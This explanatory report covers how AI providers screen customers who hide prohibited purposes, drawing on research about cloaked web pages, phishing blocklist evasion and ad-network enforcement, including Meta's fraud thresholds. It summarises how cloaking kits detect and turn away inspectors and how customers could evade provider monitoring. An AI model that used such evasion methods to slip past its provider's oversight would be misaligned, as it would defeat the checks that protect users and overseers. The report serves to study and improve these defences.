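# Automated screening of AI customers who disguise their intent

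## What can a provider see of a customer's purpose?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large AI models and sell access to them under a usage policy, which sets out what customers may use the service for. Most customers follow it. Disguised customers hide either a prohibited purpose, such as fraud, malware or training a rival model, or an identity that would bar them from buying access at all. A provider has too many accounts to interview the people behind them, so it relies mostly on gatekeepers, which are systems that decide whether to let through a customer, a request or an uploaded file. Search engines, advertising networks, app stores and malware scanners have used gatekeepers for much longer, and have dealt with people who had just as much reason to look harmless.

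### Who the rules bind, and what they forbid

The customer is whoever holds the account. A business customer often has end users, who use the product it has built on the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both, along with companies that reach its Claude models through a cloud provider. OpenAI does much the same by contract, with a services agreement in which the customer promises not to let end users break OpenAI's policies and not to trade API keys (the secret codes a program uses to log in). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require the customer to make sure that end users follow the technical documentation.

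A promise doesn't let the provider see those end users, though. If a business passes on requests from ten thousand strangers, the provider may see only one account. This is probably one reason OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have, since November 20, 2026, required prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic bans parties that resell access without its permission.

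Anthropic's long list of forbidden uses includes weapons, malicious code, scams, child sexual abuse material, election disinformation and many kinds of surveillance. A separate group of rules protects the platform. Customers may not spread an activity over several accounts to avoid detection, use another account to return after a ban (re-entry), pay with a stolen card, or train another model on Claude's outputs without permission (distillation).

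Many of these rules are hard for software to apply because they depend on facts that don't appear in the text. Anthropic allows customers to look for vulnerabilities in a computer system only if the owner has authorized it. Two customers could send identical requests when only one has the owner's permission.

### How customers reach a model

Most business customers use an API, a connection between programs. The customer's software sends text, and the provider's computers run the model on it and send back the answer. Normally nobody at the provider reads the text or the answer.

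Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the customer's own data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical process. The customer uploads a file of example prompts with the answers it wants, starts a training job, and gets a customized model. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100, so a small file can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company is closing this service. Organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and nobody will be able to start a job from January 6, 2027, though finished models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. Other companies still sell fine-tuning, including Microsoft, whose *Fine tuning* explains how to use the version on its Foundry platform.

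### Where a gatekeeper can look

The provider first learns about a customer at sign-up, when it collects a name, an email address, a country and perhaps a company. If these details are true, the provider can use them to turn away people it has banned or does not serve. It learns nothing directly about the customer's purpose, and it can't tell who will use the account later. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen login details of enterprise customers.

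A card or bank account ties a customer to a payer and can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Providers can usually keep payment data even under privacy agreements. OpenAI's *Your data* classifies billing information and usage statistics as "system data", separate from what customers write, so a promise not to keep a customer's prompts doesn't cover them. But a record of paying on time doesn't show whether a security firm is honest or criminal.

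The provider can also ask what the access is for. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, a first-time customer for Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud fills in a form with its intended use and a website address, and a student or lone developer can give a personal portfolio. Amazon opens access immediately after a successful submission, which leaves little time for anyone to investigate the answer. OpenAI used to rely more on declared purpose. It required developers to register their applications, stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later dropped registration in favor of monitoring. A stated purpose is very easy to fake, but it gives the provider something to compare with the customer's later conduct.

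When a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can inspect the training data beforehand and test the finished model afterwards. Microsoft's system fails a training job if the uploaded data contains harmful content above a set severity, and evaluates the resulting model before the customer can deploy it. In *Vision fine-tuning*, a guide to training on images, OpenAI says it scans the pictures and leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. It then tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. These checks can expose harmful examples and harmful answers to the testers' questions, but not what the customer means to do with a model that passes.

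Single requests are the most direct evidence of how a customer uses a model. A provider can score each one as it arrives with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text, an account or a pattern of behavior is to violate the policy. This score is based on the words of one exchange. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

The remaining evidence is behavior over time, the subject of much of the recent argument. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI policy head gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either request could be routine work, but together they may point to an attack. To connect them, someone has to keep both conversations.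 OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out under "zero data retention". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models from June 9, 2026, on the ground that espionage or extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests. Axios reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at some risk.

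Both companies have since tried to avoid the choice. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which software compares related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and can act on that. Anthropic's version also keeps the data in the customer's cloud account, but sends the flags to the customer, whose own staff handle them. Sending the warning to the customer makes sense if someone has stolen a bank's login, but not if the customer itself is disguising its intent. The design therefore seems to depend a good deal on Anthropic having judged the customer correctly beforehand.

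What a provider can see also depends on who runs the computers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* describes a service in which Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model, and Amazon governs how data is handled.

### How stated and real purpose come apart

A website that uses cloaking shows harmless content to reviewers and something else to other visitors. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility*, obtained ten cloaking packages from underground sellers, at prices from $167 to $13,188. An AI provider faces the same problem whenever a customer prepares something for inspection, such as a company website or a training file. A reviewer who returns looking like an ordinary visitor may find the forbidden content, because it still exists somewhere.

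A customer's conduct can also change after a provider approves it. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and Invernizzi and colleagues note that dishonest advertisers may exploit it with links that turn malicious later. OpenAI's ban on distillation also covers customers who collect outputs for product use or evaluation and later turn them into training material for a competing model. Such a customer may not have decided to do this when making the request, so the request need not contain anything false. A provider has to keep monitoring customers to catch such changes, but this one could happen entirely on the customer's own machines.

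A dual-use request is one that honest and malicious customers could both make in the same words. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", and its *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Rereading such a request doesn't help a reviewer tell the two customers apart. Any evidence that does must come from who the customer is, whose system is involved, and what else the customer has asked for.

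### Counting hits and misses

Claims about how well screening works use several rates that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are disguised, and acts on every account that a classifier scores above some threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

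- The **detection rate**, or true positive rate, is the share of truly violating cases that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that truly violate the policy: 100 of 10,000, also 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that truly violate the policy: 80 of 179, about 45%, and it falls further as violations get rarer.

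In a group of 100 disguised customers and 9,900 honest ones, this detector flags 80% of the disguised customers and 1% of the honest ones, so more than half of the accounts it flags belong to honest customers. If the provider lowers the threshold, the detector will catch more disguised customers but also flag more honest ones.

The base rate of cloaking depends heavily on the search terms. Invernizzi and colleagues cite earlier measurements, one of which found cloaked results in 2.2% of Google searches for trending keywords. For searches worded to attract illicit drug sellers, 61% of the results were cloaked.

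Companies often publish a different kind of number. *Proactive rate* (2023), by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines that rate as the percentage of content or accounts acted on that Meta found before users reported them. Suppose that software found 76 of the 80 caught accounts in the table and outsiders reported the other four. The proactive rate is 95%. If there were another 2,000 disguised accounts that nobody had noticed, the proactive rate would still be 95%, because it counts only caught accounts, but the detection rate would drop from 80% to below 4%. Meta calls the proactive rate an indicator of how effectively it detects violations, but in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) it had complained that people misread the number, and explained that it covers only content Meta removes.

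Precision, the share of removals that are correct, also doesn't count the violations a company misses. Social Media Today quotes Meta as putting it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The outlet responded that a company that removes far less will of course make fewer mistakes.

The 20 in the table is difficult to estimate because enforcement records list only what the provider caught. One way to estimate the misses is to draw a random sample of everything, flagged or not, and have people label it. Social media companies can do something like this. Meta publishes an estimate of "prevalence", which Meta's *Sharing results* describes as the percentage of times people see violating content. The method works tolerably for posts because a reviewer can usually recognize a violation from the post alone. But an AI provider can't sample conversations it has agreed not to keep,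 and a human reviewer can't judge the purpose of a dual-use request any better than the classifier could. The provider could instead send in testers who pose as customers and disguise their intent. It would then know how many disguised attempts there were, but only for the kinds of disguise the testers thought of.

### Long records and short ones

Older gatekeepers have at least been measuring their screening for years, partly in public. Invernizzi and colleagues tested their cloaking detector on 94,946 web addresses with known labels, so they could count both false positives and missed cloaking, and reported a false positive rate of 0.9%. By Meta's own account in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group judged prevalence, proactive rate and the count of content acted on reasonable metrics, and asked for more openness about how detection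 works. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), its managers made a formal assertion about the controls behind the published numbers. Meta is still changing its methods, and announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools will help to measure prevalence in its next reports.

AI providers started reporting later and mostly publish individual cases. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dates the company's first threat intelligence report to March 2025. Such reports describe customers whom Anthropic found and banned. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company did this using its own detection tools and enforcement team, as well as intelligence partners and open sources. The reports are useful for learning how disguised customers behave, but they can't establish a detection rate because they leave out the customers Anthropic didn't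 catch.

Figures from search, advertising and app stores therefore have to substitute for much that AI providers have not measured, and they are more relevant to some disguises than others. Gatekeepers in those industries are familiar with cloaking and with good conduct that lapses after approval. A search engine can fetch a suspicious page again from another address, and an app store can run a program a second time. The bolt-cutter problem is much less familiar to them, because a malware scanner checks what a program does, and the reason somebody wanted the program seldom matters.

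## How well are cloaked web pages caught?

A search engine learns what a web page contains by sending a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. The page's owner controls the server and can set it to send different content to different visitors, which is called cloaking. For example, a seller of counterfeit handbags can send the crawler a page full of popular search terms, which moves the site up the results, and send shoppers who click on the result to the shop. Dishonest advertisers cloak pages to get past an ad network's policy check. Phishers, who build fake login pages to steal passwords, cloak them to stay off the lists of dangerous sites that browsers consult.

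*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) describes a typical case. In May 2011, one of Google's results for a celebrity's Twitter account looked relevant, and Google's preview showed text and pictures about her. Clicking on it from a Windows computer led the researchers to a fake antivirus scam. When they returned posing as a crawler, the site sent them to its harmless home page.

A cloaker therefore screens visitors too, trying to keep inspectors out. The packages that Invernizzi and colleagues took apart sorted visitors by their network, their apparent browser, and how they had reached the page. Some packages came with lists of crawlers' network addresses. One list, sold for $350 a year and updated twice a day, held 54,166 addresses, mainly those of search engines. Another covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies. The $350 list never included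 the researchers' own addresses, although they later learned that some sites they had crawled used it. The packages also relied on the same few signals and ignored subtler ones that academics had already published. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest that the sellers had no reason to improve the packages as long as simple methods worked.

### Comparing what different visitors get

If at least one inspector gets past the cloaker's filter, two visitors to the same address will receive different pages, and detectors look for that difference. Wang and colleagues visited each page three times: as a person clicking through from a search result, as Google's crawler, and as a person who hadn't come from a search engine. They also compared the page with the snippet under its search result, which comes from the page the real crawler received.

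Honest websites also vary, which makes the comparison difficult. News pages change by the hour, advertisements rotate, and many sites rearrange themselves for phones or for visitors from another country. To measure this ordinary variation, Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, fetched every page three times with each of 11 visitor profiles. The profiles ranged from a bare program that announced itself as Google's crawler to a mobile browser on a phone network. If a page differs as much between visits with the same profile as between visits with different profiles, the difference is probably weak evidence of cloaking. They also compared what the pages were about. CNN's mobile and desktop pages look different but cover the same subjects, whereas a cloaked page may be about something else.

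A classifier learned to weigh these comparisons from the 94,946 labeled addresses, of which 75,079 were popular websites that the researchers assumed to be honest and 19,867 were counterfeit luxury shops from an earlier project. It labeled 95.5% of the addresses correctly, but labeling every address honest would have been correct 79% of the time. The classifier caught 82.0% of the cloaked shops, missing about 3,600, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest sites, or about 700.

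Some of those errors were mistakes in the labels. A few popular sites carried cloaked ads, probably without their owners' knowledge, and some of the counterfeit shops had closed or had never cloaked. Others were real mistakes by the classifier. Many shops were so unstable that their random error messages looked like ordinary variation, and some honest sites showed a "checking your browser" page that the classifier mistook for cloaking. The authors expect the miss rate to be lower in practice, but not negligible.

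I would put more weight on a different problem, which is where the cloaked examples came from.

The cloaked pages all belonged to one trade, and an earlier project had already found them. An 82% detection rate on such pages is weak evidence of the rate for cloakers nobody had noticed yet.

The share of correct flags would also fall on ordinary pages. In the labeled sample, where a fifth of the addresses were shops, about 96% of the flags were right. If only 1.1% of pages cloaked, as Wang and colleagues found for trending searches on Google, about half the flags would be wrong at the same error rates. Invernizzi and colleagues found no threshold that was clearly best, and left the choice to whoever runs the system. Using fewer profiles saves money, but the most basic setup they considered acceptable missed about twice as many cloaked pages as the full one. A version that grouped pages without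 learning from labeled examples did much worse, with a detection rate of 61.1% and a false positive rate of 9.7%.

### How much cloaking gets through

Invernizzi and colleagues then ran the full detector on 135,577 unlabeled addresses collected from Google using terms popular with scammers. It flagged 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury goods, and 4.9% of ads for weight-loss products and popular mobile software. If the error rates from the labeled sample held here, the true shares would be about 13% and 5%. The researchers don't claim that Google failed to catch these pages, because they didn't check whether Google removed them later.

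Most cloaked search results redirected visitors to another address, while 60.6% of cloaked ads changed the content of the page. A detector that looked only for redirects would raise very few false alarms, but it would miss most cloaked ads.

Wang and colleagues tracked search results on Google, Yahoo and Bing for five months in 2011. For trending searches, cloaked pages made up 1.11% of Google's results in the first two months, compared with 0.84% of Yahoo's and 0.25% of Bing's. For searches about medicines, the shares were 9.4%, 7.7% and 4.0%. Later authors quote two extreme figures from this work. The first, 2.2%, is from Google's worst day for trending searches, and the second, 61%, is for a single search phrase about Viagra. For the median medicine search, 7% of results were cloaked.

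The researchers tracked large networks of linked spam sites that appeared on Google and Yahoo but never on Bing, and concluded that cloakers were putting little effort into Bing. Bing's low figures therefore don't show that it was better at detection. The researchers also checked some of their own flags by hand and found that 29 of 317 on Google were harmless. They call this a false positive rate of 9.1%, but in the terms used here it means a precision of about 91%. The 9.1% can't be compared with the 0.9% reported by Invernizzi and colleagues.

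Nearly 40% of cloaked results for trending searches dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. Some may have dropped for reasons unrelated to cloaking. Cloaked results for medicine searches dropped out more slowly, with 30% gone after two days, compared with 45% for trending searches. More than 80% of the cloaked pages were still cloaked a week later. Most cloaked results stayed in the results for at least 12 hours, which Wang and colleagues thought was probably long enough to make money.

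### What cloaking does to blocklists

Experimenters who build their own cloaked pages can count the ones that every detector missed, which studies of live search results can't do. *PhishFarm* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2019) describes a test with 2,380 harmless phishing sites, all imitating PayPal with its permission. Each site used one of six filters modeled on real phishing software, including one that let everybody in. The researchers put the sites online, reported them to ten anti-phishing organizations and watched whether browsers began to block them.

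Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, a later talk by one of the co-authors, gives the main results:

| | Successfully crawled | Blocked in any browser | Mean time to blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloaking | 97.4% | 49.4% | 126 minutes |
| Cloaking | 61.4% | 23.0% | 238 minutes |

Cloaking roughly halved the chance that a blocklist would catch a site, and nearly doubled the delay when it did. The blocklists caught none of the sites that opened only for mobile devices. But cloaking doesn't explain all the misses in the table, because the blocklists also missed half of the uncloaked sites, even though crawlers got into nearly all of them. The experiment assumes that blocklists treat harmless copies, which no real victim ever reported, the same as real attacks. After the researchers disclosed the results, the organizations improved their handling of several kinds of cloaking.

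Evasion still slowed the blocklists in a follow-up experiment. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) put 2,862 new test sites online over nine months and monitored the blocklists behind the main browsers. Plain sites stayed unblocked for as little as 55 minutes on average. Common evasion methods raised this to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes, and made detection up to 19% less likely. One class of evasion, which depended on visitors' behavior, avoided the blocklists completely. Doupé reports a similar result for 150 test sites that waited for the visitor to interact with the page. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them, and Microsoft Edge blocked 21.

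A few hours matter because phishing attacks are short. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, worked with a large financial company that phishers commonly imitate. Fake pages often load images or scripts from the real company's website, so the company can see some of the people who visit them. Over a year the researchers recorded 4.8 million visits by known customers, and estimated that the method covered 39.1% of the known phishing hosts aimed at the company.

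The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Anti-phishing organizations detected it nearly nine hours after the first victim arrived, by which time it had drawn 62.73% of its victims. Browser warnings then cut the success of attacks to less than half its earlier level within two hours. At least 7.42% of the known customers who visited a fake page later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

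The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the victims, and every large attack the researchers inspected used cloaking. Cloaking was already normal among phishing sites, so that alone doesn't show that it made these attacks large. The large attacks also had unusually complete copies of the company's website, and their operators moved to new addresses when the old ones appeared on a blocklist.

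### How both sides have adapted

Invernizzi and colleagues considered their detector viable against the cloaking of its day but didn't expect it to work forever. They advised operators to check regularly which visitor profiles they still needed. They expected cloakers to become more selective about visitors, so detection would take more resources, but the cloakers would also lose some of their audience. In the long run, they preferred to use real visitors instead of imitating them. A browser could compare the page it receives with a short digest of what the crawler saw, then warn the user or report any mismatch. But fast-changing pages would set off false alarms, reports might reveal private content, and attackers could send false reports to get an honest site removed.

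*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser extension, Spartacus, that makes an ordinary user look like a security crawler, so that a cloaked phishing site hides its fake login page from that user. Between November 2020 and July 2021, browsers with the extension visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses, and 82.3% of the addresses withheld the phishing content. In a subset of 45,526 addresses, existing anti-phishing systems had caught only 46.8% after five days. Spartacus and those systems together covered 99.8%.

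Phishers must either lose potential victims who use Spartacus or relax their filters, which lets real crawlers in as well. But a cloaked site stays open to everyone who doesn't use the extension. Spartacus also has no effect on sites that don't cloak, so its usefulness depends on how common cloaking is.

Estimates of how common cloaking is differ. Zhang and colleagues found it in 96.52% of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to build their sites. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, found no evasion of any kind in 21.8% of 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. The difference is probably due mostly to the choice of samples. Most of the kits in the first study came from the company Cisco, and all of those cloaked. Another 512 came from a public collection that Ousat and colleagues also drew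 on, and 80% of those cloaked.

Ousat and colleagues also found a lot of copying. In 126 kits the list of blocked addresses was practically identical, and the evasion methods changed little over the period. That is encouraging for defenders, though the researchers caution that more sophisticated kits may have escaped collection. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, is more worried. In *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, it proposes measuring blocklist delays permanently, arguing that a trick used by a few gangs can quickly spread to the rest.

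Detectors have meanwhile become more flexible. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) uses a language model to choose a browser, country and type of network for visiting a suspicious page, based on which past visits to similar pages succeeded or failed. In a 21-day trial on 32,487 suspicious addresses, the best model reached 88.0% accuracy and took about 17 seconds per address. Combined with existing phishing detectors, the system raised detection by up to 33.8% over a standard setup, but that setup was an automated browser visiting from a US cloud service, which cloakers can easily recognize. The system used 91 profiles, compared with the 11 that Invernizzi and colleagues had chosen by hand.

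Trying more guises doesn't solve the problem of honest sites that block robots. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) tested eight kinds of crawler on 1,902 websites and found that between 5.3% and 8.1% of landing pages turned them away. For one common crawler, on sites where it could visit at least six pages, refusals rose from 0.2% on the first page to 10.4% on the following ones. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which the advertising and tracking domains researchers encountered varied by up to 19% depending on the choice of crawler and sites' bot defenses. On an ordinary sample of the web, a crawler may meet more honest refusals than cloaked pages, and a detector that treated every difference as suspicious would mostly flag honest sites.

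### What carries over to AI providers

A cloaked page has to show its hidden content to strangers, so an inspector can pose as one. By contrast, an AI customer can't show the provider one request and the model another, because the system that runs the model receives the whole text. A provider that checks requests there doesn't need to uncover a hidden version, but it has no second version to compare with the first. The provider also can't see what the customer does with the answer, which is often the only difference between an honest dual-use request and a malicious one.

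Cloakers need an audience, which also helps defenders in ways an AI provider can't count on. Strict filters turn away visitors the cloaker wants, and any visitor who gets through may report the site. A customer who uses a model's answers privately, to write malware or train a rival model, loses nothing by keeping everyone else out. Even when the output reaches victims, they may not know which model produced it, so their complaints may never reach the provider.

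Comparing views can still help with anything a customer shows to both the provider and the public. A provider could revisit the website a company gave when applying for access, or try the company's product as an ordinary user, and compare what it finds with the declared purpose. The evidence from the web suggests that a mismatch is a reason to look more closely rather than proof, since honest companies also change their sites and block automated visitors.

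Late detection is less useful to an AI provider than to a browser maker. Once a blocklist includes a phishing site, browsers can warn everyone who has not yet visited it. An AI provider that identifies a disguised customer can close the account, but the customer keeps every answer the model has already given.

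## How well does ad review stop dishonest advertisers?

Ad networks such as Google's and Meta's sell space on search pages, in social media feeds and on other websites. A dishonest advertiser may cloak the page behind an ad, but the network can also check the advertiser's account, payment method and earlier ads. Like AI providers, these networks can ask customers who they are, watch what they do and close their accounts, and they earn money from the customers they let in.

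### From sign-up to suspension

Ad networks can start their review by verifying who an advertiser is, before the advertiser submits anything. They may show users part of this information next to the ad. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, 98% of the ads Australians saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers. Meta verifies some advertisers, including those who run political ads, but sells most ads to anyone with a user account.

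Next, software examines the ad and the page it links to. Google's models also use the account's age and campaign behavior. By the end of 2025, they reviewed most Responsive Search Ads, a text format for search pages, as soon as advertisers submitted them. An ad that passes starts running, but software may check it again later, and users can report it.

If the network concludes that an advertiser is dishonest, it can suspend the account, which stops all its ads at once. The same person may come back with a new account, and a network that hasn't verified identities will have trouble noticing.

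### What Google's totals count

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. The company links only 602 million of the ads (about 7%) and 4 million of the accounts (about 16%) to scams. Many of the other ads broke rules on trademarks, personalization or local legal requirements, which an advertiser can do by mistake.

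Google also reports that it stopped "over 99%" of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them. Like Meta's proactive rate, this is a share of what the company caught. But a pull-quote in the same report and Google's Australian post both give the figure as over 99% of "policy-violating ads", which most readers would take for a detection rate. If another billion violating ads had run without Google noticing, it would still have stopped 99% of the caught ads in time, but only about 88% of all violating ads. Google doesn't publish an estimate of how many it missed.

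The report gives a "detection rate" of more than 97% for the websites that carry Google's ads. This figure is the share of enforcement decisions that involved AI. Google acted on 480 million web pages, and its AI systems contributed to 467 million of those decisions.

Google also claims to have cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%. That could matter a lot to honest businesses, but Google doesn't say how many suspensions were incorrect in either year or how it identifies them. An 80% cut could have left about 249,000 accounts wrongly suspended in 2025, if 1% of that year's 24.9 million suspensions were incorrect, or about 25,000 if 0.1% were.

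### Counting errors from outside

Outsiders can count the violations an ad network misses if they can see every ad it lets through. Facebook comes fairly close to allowing this with its Ad Library, a public website that lists the ads now running on Meta's platforms. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) used the library to check one rule, which required political advertisers to confirm their identity and location, declare each political ad, and name whoever paid for it. An advertiser who didn't declare an ad could avoid the other requirements unless Facebook noticed.

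From July 2020 to February 2021, the researchers tried to collect every ad from every page that had recently run a known political ad. They visited each page about once a day and gathered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Fourteen days after an ad first appeared, they checked whether Facebook had marked it as political and taken it down.

People often disagree about whether an ad is political, so the researchers looked for misses they could identify without judging an ad's content. Facebook required candidates, parties and similar organizations to declare all their ads, whatever their content. The researchers identified these advertisers' pages from election registers, curated lists and the categories that pages had chosen for themselves. They counted a miss whenever one of these pages ran an ad that the advertiser hadn't declared and Facebook hadn't detected.

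| Ads from clearly political pages | Undeclared | Detected by Facebook | Detection rate | Missed, as a share of all their political ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 122,973 | 6,010 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| United States | 11,356 | 416 | 3.7% | 0.96% |

The last two columns describe the same misses. In the United States, Facebook appears to have missed less than 1% of political ads, mostly because advertisers had declared nearly all of them. It usually missed the ads that advertisers hadn't declared. Users outside the United States saw more undeclared ads, and in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, Facebook missed between 30% and 45% of ads from political pages. Le Pochat and colleagues conclude that enforcement was worse outside the United States. But Facebook's detection rate was no higher in the United States than in the world as a whole, so the difference seems to come more from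 how often advertisers declared their ads than from how well Facebook looked for them.

To measure false positives, three of the authors labeled a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had taken down as political in the United States. They judged 166 of them (55%) not to be political and 65 (22%) to be political, and couldn't agree on the other 69, so precision was between 22% and 45%. The mistakes included many ads for ordinary products and a few that had apparently matched a keyword, such as ads for a shop called "Mayors".

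The 55% is the share of flags that were wrong, though the paper calls it a false positive rate. If the American error rate held worldwide, about 40,000 of the 72,678 ads that Facebook detected weren't political. Facebook would then have wrongly flagged only about 0.14% of the sample's more than 29 million nonpolitical ads after they had started running. Most of its flags were still wrong because undeclared political ads were rare. The authors also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers submitted 238 nonpolitical ads that a careless reviewer might take for political ones. Facebook wrongly prohibited ten, or 4.2%, and Google prohibited none.

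The audit covers only part of the review process. Ads that Facebook rejected at submission never reached the Ad Library. The company reported rejecting about 3.3 million ads aimed at the United States in the eight months before the 2020 election, from advertisers who hadn't completed authorization. The detection rate for the whole process could therefore be far higher than 4.9%, but it's hard to know how much higher because an advertiser can resubmit a rejected ad until it passes, and each failed attempt may count as a rejection. The audit also couldn't include pages that had never declared a political ad and never been caught running one.

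Most of these advertisers were barely disguised. Many had labeled their pages as belonging to a politician or political organization, and some may have omitted the declaration by accident. A skilled fraudster would presumably be harder to find. The low detection rate suggests that Facebook's software made little use of information Facebook already had.

Facebook often detected ads too late to keep users from seeing them. It caught the median detected ad in under two days, but the median political ad ran for less than three days. Users had seen the detected ads more than 2 billion times before Facebook caught them.

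Getting caught also had few visible consequences. Of 13,900 pages with a detected ad, only 458 later disappeared from Facebook, and all of the 75 pages with the most detections kept advertising. After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States. More than a thousand pages that had run only declared political ads then ran 71,426 undeclared ones. The ban stopped advertisers who kept following the declaration rule, which gave those who broke it an advantage.

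### How certain Meta wanted to be

An audit like this can't show whether a company's software fails to notice violations or the company decides not to act on them. In November and December 2025, Reuters published several stories about internal Meta documents that bear on this question. The full text of the stories is on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Reuters chose what to quote from a large cache, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

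According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, a threshold that gives much more weight to avoiding wrongful bans than to catching fraudsters. Advertisers with a score of 90% kept their accounts, even though nine out of ten of them are fraudsters if the scores are accurate. Meta charged suspects below the threshold more to win its ad auctions. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspects less competitive, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

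Higher prices are reasonable when the software is unsure, because they harm an honest advertiser less than a ban would. But Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad that still ran, which made up for part of the revenue it lost. When Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its top 200 advertisers, broke its rules on deception, it raised the prices it charged the company. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties. A reporter who went to find the company's registered address discovered that the address didn't exist.

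In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted questionable advertisers also had a revenue limit. It wasn't supposed to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", about 26 times as much. The two amounts aren't exactly comparable, because Meta can resell the space when it blocks an ad, so removing more than $135 million of scam ads could reduce its revenue by only $135 million. Even so, a firm limit of this size would have prevented the team from removing most of these ads.

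The documents also describe leniency toward repeat offenders. Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more ads, so even honest ones would collect more mistaken strikes. A fair system might account for that by looking at the share of ads that break the rules, but 500 strikes is a lot for any advertiser. Reuters gives no specific reply from Meta on this point.

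Meta's largest internal estimate was that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Stone called this "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but wouldn't give it. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. User reports are better evidence than removals because they can include ads that Meta missed, but they might also fall if people stopped bothering to report. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

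Some scams got through because Meta's written policies didn't cover them, so even a perfect detector of policy violations would have missed them. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### When Meta tried harder

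With Chinese advertisers, Meta's results depended on how much effort it put into enforcement. In 2024 Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese companies advertising to people abroad, and calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned ads. A dedicated team using stronger enforcement cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hadn't ordered it to disband but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

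*Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) gives Meta's figures for the same period on ads placed through resellers, the large Chinese agencies that sell Meta's ads. Meta had proactively detected and disabled more than 99% of the reseller-linked accounts found to violate its fraud policies. The 99% leaves out accounts that Meta never found, so it is consistent with 16% of Chinese revenue coming from banned ads.

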